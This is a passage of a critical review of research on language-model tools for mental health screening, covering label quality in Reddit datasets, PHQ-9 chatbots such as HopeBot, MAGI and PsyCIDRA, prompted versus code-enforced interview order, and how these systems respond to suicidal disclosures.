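The team's most direct evidence on explanations comes from *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*, which compares PK-iL with a baseline. To provide user-level explainability, PK-iL labels passages of a post with the names of clinical symptoms. The baseline highlights the words the language model weighted most, and the clinician must work out how they relate to the scale. The experts found 70% of the PK-iL explanations beneficial, compared with 47% of the baseline explanations, with an inter-rater agreement of 0.72.

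The raters were the experts who had helped build CSSRS 2.0. They had just spent hours matching posts to C-SSRS conditions, so they would naturally prefer explanations that use those conditions. Other clinicians might too, but the team didn't ask any.

A bigger problem is that the team told the raters that humans had written the PK-iL explanations and language models had written the others, when models had written both. The team said this was "to control for bias", presumably against machine-written text. But describing only one set as human-written creates that bias, because it gives raters who trust people more than models a reason to favour PK-iL. The team could have avoided this by giving no source, or the same source for both.

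Some of the 23-point gap may well be real, because a named symptom is more useful to a clinician than scattered highlighted words. The study can't show how much, because the team didn't report how many explanations the experts rated, and an explanation rated "beneficial" isn't necessarily correct. In the 30% that the experts did not find beneficial, the team saw that the models had trouble telling casual remarks from serious ones. For example, one user joked about wanting to kill themselves out of boredom in class, and described a genuine clinical problem much further down the post.

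### A second look at PRIMATE's labels

PK-iL's results on PRIMATE can be only as reliable as the dataset's labels. In *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024) noticed that larger language models did no better than a small one, DistilBERT, at detecting loss of interest, and suspected that the labels were at fault. Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, re-annotated 170 posts for that symptom. She marked it as "mentioned" if the post referred to it without giving its duration or intensity, and as "answerable" if there was clear evidence of it.

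Her labels agreed with the originals barely more than by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 9% for "mentioned" and 3% for "answerable". Most of the errors were false positives. Of the posts labeled in PRIMATE as showing loss of interest, she found the symptom mentioned in 27% and clearly present in 9%. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing somebody else.

The sample post that Gupta and colleagues printed to illustrate their labels has the same fault. They took "I start crying out of the blue and everything is just so heavy" as an answer to the question about interest and pleasure. Crying suggests low mood, but it is hardly evidence that the writer has stopped enjoying things.

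Milintsevich and colleagues acknowledge most of the re-annotation's limits. There was only one annotator, so nobody knows how well a second clinician would have agreed with her. Loss of interest is notoriously hard to identify, and the other eight symptoms may have better labels. The researchers also chose posts on which DistilBERT had made at least one mistake, which could favour badly labelled ones. This selection has a limited effect, because the 170 posts came from a random set of only 200. Even if the original labels were right on all of the other 30, raw agreement on "mentioned" would rise only from 56% to about 63%.

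### Current models on the same task

Sheth's group later tested newer models on PRIMATE. *Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health* (Roy, Surana and colleagues, 2025) reported accuracies of 0.92 to 0.94 for three of the four general models prompted to find PHQ-9 symptoms. However, the team replaced PRIMATE's labels with a new answer key. GPT-4o marked the symptoms, and the team kept only the outputs that three clinicians agreed with. The released GPT-4o set has 40 posts for the PHQ-9. The test leaves out posts on which GPT-4o and the clinicians disagreed, which are probably the difficult ones. The results for the two open models are identical to the last digit for depression and anxiety, which looks like a copying error.

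In *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, Chen (2026) compared two ways of labeling severity with three recent models, a comparison that was missing for Text-Davinci-003. In one, the model marked the PHQ-9 symptoms in a post, and a fixed rule turned the count into a severity label. In the other, the model reasoned freely and chose the label itself. The tests used 706 posts from each of two Reddit datasets. Marking symptoms did not significantly improve agreement with the human labels for the two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

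It also missed most of the severe cases. When a "severe" label required five symptoms, both models missed 42 of the 50 severe posts from mental health forums, compared with 16 and 19 when they reasoned freely. Chen attributed the extra misses to counting symptoms, because a model that worked through the same symptoms but chose the label itself missed far fewer. People mention only a few symptoms in a post, so they rarely reach a five-symptom cutoff designed for an interview that covers all nine. PK-iL's one-symptom cutoff is too easily met. Changing the cutoff can't make up for information missing from the post, which is a good argument for the follow-up questions that Gupta and colleagues set out to generate.

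Chen found that the stronger models labeled posts more consistently with the symptom rule. When they repeated the task on the other dataset, 21 and 29 of 706 labels changed with the rule, compared with 105 and 132 with free reasoning. Nearly all of the models' supporting quotations also appeared word for word in the posts. This makes such a system much easier for a clinician to audit, although it is no more accurate.

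### Labels without patients

All of these experiments compare a model's reading of a post with a human's reading of the same post, and none involved interviewing the writers. This is not unusual in the field. *AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of depression detection on social media and found that 76.5% of labels came from human annotation of posts, 10.3% from questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, and 7.4% from clinicians or medical records. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues, 2025) found 59 new datasets, of which only six used questionnaires. The most common method was to accept people's own statements in their posts that they had a diagnosis. A scoping review, *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (2026), counts 104 studies that inferred mental health from signs such as forum membership or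 keywords, and six that used clinical or administrative records.

Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, recommend clinical interviews or validated questionnaires, and warn that a yes/no label loses information about severity. By that standard, expert labels based on the C-SSRS are better than average, but an expert who reads a post can judge only what is in it. Shani and Stade also point out that the PHQ-9, designed for primary care, is less accurate in specialist mental health settings. Applying it to a stranger's post departs much further from its intended use.

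Weak labels can also make a model look better than it is. Tang and colleagues report that models trained on questionnaires or clinical assessments scored significantly worse than those trained on labels from crowd workers, although their printed test statistic is far too small for the significance they give. The direction of the difference makes sense, because crowd workers and models respond to the same words, while a clinical assessment depends on much that a person never posts.

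Research on detecting suicide risk on social media is no stronger. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, judged 13 of 18 studies to be at high risk of bias and the other five to be at unclear risk. Small samples and a lack of independent validation were common faults, and PK-iL's test on 235 posts has both.

There are better data sources than Reddit posts. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 text datasets from outside social media, including interviews, clinical notes and telemedicine messages with PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores. Access to many is restricted or requires an agreement, but researchers could use data like the telemedicine messages to check a model's PHQ-9 result against the patient's own.

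## Evidence from patients and working systems

Sheth's group also built a prototype chatbot for people already receiving mental health care, described in *Demo Alleviate* (Roy, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023). It asks about their medication and helps with problems, and it checks whether they are following their clinician's recommendations. In one screenshot it praises a user for exercising on five days that week. It also monitors every conversation for signs of an emergency.

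Alleviate builds a knowledge graph of each patient from the clinician's notes and earlier chats, and links it to medical databases. Clinical guidelines restrict the paths the software can take through this graph, much as the 2022 article proposed using a guideline as a filter. For the emergency check, the software measures how similar the user's words are to concepts from clinical questionnaires, and alerts emergency services when it finds a match. PK-iL uses the same kind of matching, which can mistake a denial for a disclosure. In Alleviate, that error could send emergency services to someone who doesn't need them, and a missed match could leave someone without help.

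The paper describes the design and comes with a short video, but it reports no evaluation with patients. The ProKnow demonstration didn't involve patients either; Roy and colleagues simulated the user's replies from annotated Reddit conversations. They called that system a work in progress with Prisma Health, the largest healthcare provider in South Carolina, and announced that the prototype would be used there. No account of that use, or results from Prisma's patients, appears to have been published. The evidence on how such systems work with people comes from other groups.

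### The PHQ-9 as a conversation

HopeBot is a chatbot that administers the PHQ-9 by text or voice. *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 132 adults in the UK and China. They first filled in the standard form themselves, then answered the same nine questions in conversation with the chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4o asked the questions and assigned each reply to one of the four answer categories. If someone said "maybe sometimes?", it offered the standard options. Ordinary code then added up the score, so the model could not get the arithmetic wrong.

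The two sets of scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. 59 participants got exactly the same total both times. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* gives a lower range, 0.70 to 0.80, for chatbots compared with the traditional PHQ-9 and GAD-7. But everyone completed the form first and then the chatbot version in the same session, so they could remember their answers, which probably raised the agreement.

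Even so, 37 participants (28%) moved into a neighbouring severity category. Most differences were a point or two, but a small change near a score of 10 can affect whether a clinic follows up with someone.

Guo and colleagues recruited volunteers, about 70% of whom had minimal or mild symptoms. No clinician interviewed them, so the study shows that a chatbot can reproduce the form's results, including its false positives, but not which score was more accurate. Of the 75 participants who explained which result they trusted more, 53 chose the chatbot's. They liked its guidance and examples, while some who preferred the form said the chatbot had made them overthink.

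A longer interview might improve on the form. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström and colleagues (2025) tested an AI interviewer that forms a hypothesis about a person's disorder and then checks it against the DSM-5 criteria. For depression, its results agreed with the clinician diagnoses that participants reported better than standard rating scales did, but for generalized anxiety there was no significant difference. Participants' memories of a diagnosis are a weak reference, though, because the diagnosis may be years old.

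### The same model with and without a procedure

None of these studies isolates the effect of the procedure. MAGI, a system from Tsinghua University and several partners, comes closer because its developers compared several ways of running a psychiatric interview. It follows the MINI, a structured interview that clinicians use to diagnose the main psychiatric disorders. One component selects the next question from the MINI's branching tree, another puts it into conversational language, and a third checks that the person has answered it before the interview moves on. A fourth then applies the diagnostic criteria and links each conclusion to what the person said.

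Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MAGI*, had experts rate interviews with simulated participants on a five-point scale:

| Interviewer | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.35 | 3.29 |
| Diagnostic knowledge added | 3.54 | 3.51 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| MINI tree enforced | 3.52 | 3.48 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| Full MAGI system | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.46 |

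The comparison between the first and third rows is the closest to a test of the 2022 argument. Enforcing the tree raised the scores by no more than 0.02, less than giving the model diagnostic criteria did. The full system improved completeness by 0.15 and guidance by 0.17, but it also rephrases questions, explains terms and responds to distress. The raters scored the quality of the dialogue, so an interviewer that omitted a question about suicide could still have scored reasonably well.

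MAGI's procedure had a much larger effect on how models interpreted finished interviews. Bi and colleagues used 1,002 interviews from a study at university mental health services, and two licensed psychologists supplied the reference diagnoses. When GPT-4o judged suicide risk directly from the transcripts, it agreed poorly with the psychologists (Cohen's kappa of 0.36). Letting it reason freely lowered kappa to 0.32, but having it work through the diagnostic criteria step by step raised kappa to 0.94. Three other models improved by similar amounts. For depression, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.34 to 0.54, while for generalized anxiety it fell from 0.84 to 0.83.

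Chen's result on Reddit posts was in the opposite direction, probably because MINI interviewers ask about every criterion, while a post doesn't cover them all. The suicide result is still surprisingly good, but it would be more convincing if a separate group had repeated it with diagnoses from clinicians who had interviewed the patients.

In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) tested a looser form of clinical guidance on people. They randomly assigned adult volunteers in Iran to one of two interviewers, both based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One had plain instructions. The other, part of a system called PsyCIDRA, also had a private notepad, 60 short expert-written guides for situations such as guarded answers, and access to the diagnostic descriptions in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Neither had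 to follow a fixed list of questions. A second component turned each transcript into a report for a clinician. Two psychologists who didn't know which interviewer had produced each transcript judged whether it supported a diagnosis.

PsyCIDRA agreed with the psychologists on whether to suggest a diagnosis in 79.6% of 49 interviews, compared with 65.4% of 52 interviews for a system given plain instructions. The groups were so small that this gap could be due to chance. PsyCIDRA's extra guidance improved ratings of rapport and flow, but the psychologists rated the plain interviewer slightly higher on diagnostic inquiry (3.68 out of 5, against 3.53). Much of PsyCIDRA's advantage seems to have come from the report stage. When both report writers worked from the same transcripts, PsyCIDRA's withheld a diagnosis in 39 of the 58 cases where the psychologists had withheld one, and the plain report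 writer did so in 27.

Because the psychologists saw only the transcripts, they could agree with a system that had failed to ask about something important. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for any study of questioning.

The largest benefit from added clinical structure comes from a study of therapy. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) assigned 227 participants to a licensed therapist, a general model, or the same model with a clinical reasoning layer made by the company Limbic. Expert clinicians rated the sessions without knowing who or what had conducted them, and the layer raised scores for therapeutic competence by 43% over the models alone. Limbic also reports that 52% of app users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared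 with 33% of those with less. This second comparison is weak evidence of an effect, because the layer is most active in structured sessions, and people who complete more of them may be more likely to recover anyway. The study also comes from the company that sells the product, and therapy requires far more than asking questions in the right order.

### Instructions or enforcement

Sheth's group has kept its position since general chat models arrived. In a 2023 article on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic knowledge, Sheth, Roy and Gaur pointed out that people can follow guidelines and safety constraints in healthcare and explain how they did so, and they wanted AI systems to be able to do the same. Gaur and Sheth then argued that safety and explainability depend on consistency and reliability, and that ChatGPT could produce unsafe answers despite its guardrails.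 They again proposed building in procedures and knowledge graphs. This argument is broader than the one from 2022, and it no longer depends on models being as crude as GPT-3.

The obvious reply is that a capable model can be given the procedure in its prompt. Text-Davinci-003 had already done well with clinical conditions written into its prompt. HopeBot uses a prompt to control the order of the questions, though code calculates the score. Guo and colleagues found no substantive departures from the intended sequence in repeated trial runs, and the final sample had no missing PHQ-9 answers. Since GPT-4o could do this in spring 2025, a newer model should have little trouble asking nine questions in order.

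Surveys outside medicine offer some support too. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, covers one that administered a 123-question survey with conditional branches. None of the three studies it examines reported invented questions or questions out of order. The models may have followed their instructions, or other software may have kept the order.

The best evidence for enforcement comes from cancer care. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of interviewing virtual patients. In the first, three models conducted the interviews with a complete follow-up form in the prompt, including the rules for skipping questions. In the second, a program chose the next group of questions, and the model only worded them and interpreted the replies.

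All three prompted models completed a 10-question form accurately, but longer forms caused trouble. On a 45-question form without branches, GPT-4.1 repeated questions 29 times and never finished within the 80-turn limit. On a 53-question form with branches, Qwen-Plus ended the conversation early 20 times, skipped or missed questions 13 times and took the wrong branch 10 times. With the program in control, Qwen-Plus interpreted answers accurately on all three forms. It also needed fewer turns, because the program grouped related questions.

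The program also gave the model examples of similar answers, so its control of the question order doesn't account for the whole gain in accuracy. Liu and colleagues published error counts only for the prompted chatbots, and newer models may stray from the form less. Still, the pattern makes sense. The PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the short C-SSRS screener all have fewer than 10 questions. Instructions may be enough for the first two, but the C-SSRS has a branch, which the 10-question form did not. A full diagnostic interview is closer to the forms on which the prompted models failed. Code that selects the next question is easy to write, which weakens the case for leaving the order to a model, even one that usually gets it right.

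Following a fixed procedure can make a model less accurate. *ProMed* (2025) tested models that question a patient before answering a medical problem. Telling them to follow the Calgary–Cambridge framework, a widely used guide to medical interviewing, lowered their accuracy on one of the two datasets. A model trained to seek the most informative answer probably wastes questions when it has to follow a set sequence. This is a reasonable objection to scripting an open diagnostic interview, but it hardly applies to the PHQ-9, where the score requires an answer to every question.

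The order of the questions also doesn't guarantee that they are well worded. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared 10 interviews by a language model with six by clinicians, all with simulated patients. The model opened 77% of its questions in yes/no form, compared with 34% for the clinicians, and often added an alternative. For example, it asked whether someone had seen a doctor about their anxiety or was seeking help for the first time. Such questions can encourage people to talk, but they would be a problem in a suicide screener, because a plain "yes" doesn't show which part of the question the person means.

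### When someone discloses suicidal thoughts

Any system that administers the full PHQ-9 will ask about thoughts of death or self-harm, and some people will say yes. Its response to those answers can't depend on the total score, because someone who has these thoughts nearly every day but reports no other symptom scores only 3.

HopeBot responds to crisis language with a supportive message and helpline details. Participants rated its handling of sensitive topics 7.6 out of 10, but some found its replies shallow or repetitive. When people disclosed intense emotions, it often repeated that it was not a licensed psychologist and advised them to seek professional help. The advice is correct, but someone who has just described wanting to die could easily feel dismissed by it.

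Mohammadi and colleagues told their interviewers to stop if they identified acute danger. The software then displayed a fixed message directing the person to human or emergency support and flagged the session for review. MAGI instead responds to any sign of suicidal thoughts with more detailed questions about risk, and it keeps the person on the topic even if they try to change it. If five turns fail to clarify a reply, MAGI offers a choice between two set answers.

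Both approaches have drawbacks. An interviewer that stops at once collects no information about method, intent or plan, and it ends the conversation when the person may have nobody else to talk to. MAGI collects this information, but a forced choice is a poor way to treat someone with mixed feelings about dying.

The human support around MAGI makes its persistence more defensible. In the university study, participants who showed signs of depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts received an immediate referral to a hotline and an assessment by a licensed clinician within 72 hours. For high-risk cases, the researchers also alerted the institution. Without the hotline referral and the alert, 72 hours would be far too long for someone in immediate danger. A clinic that installed the software without similar staff would be good at finding people at risk but would have nobody to refer them to.

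The Iranian trial provides little evidence about how the software itself affects safety. The psychologists flagged safety concerns in two of the 52 plain interviews and three of the 49 with PsyCIDRA. Two of those three involved the handling of a crisis, so the expert guides did not prevent such failures. A safe response mattered most in the six sessions that triggered the safety stop, but the analysis excluded four of them, which had ended early. The records of the stopped sessions show that the referral message appeared and the system requested a human review, but not how quickly anyone responded or whether the person received any care.
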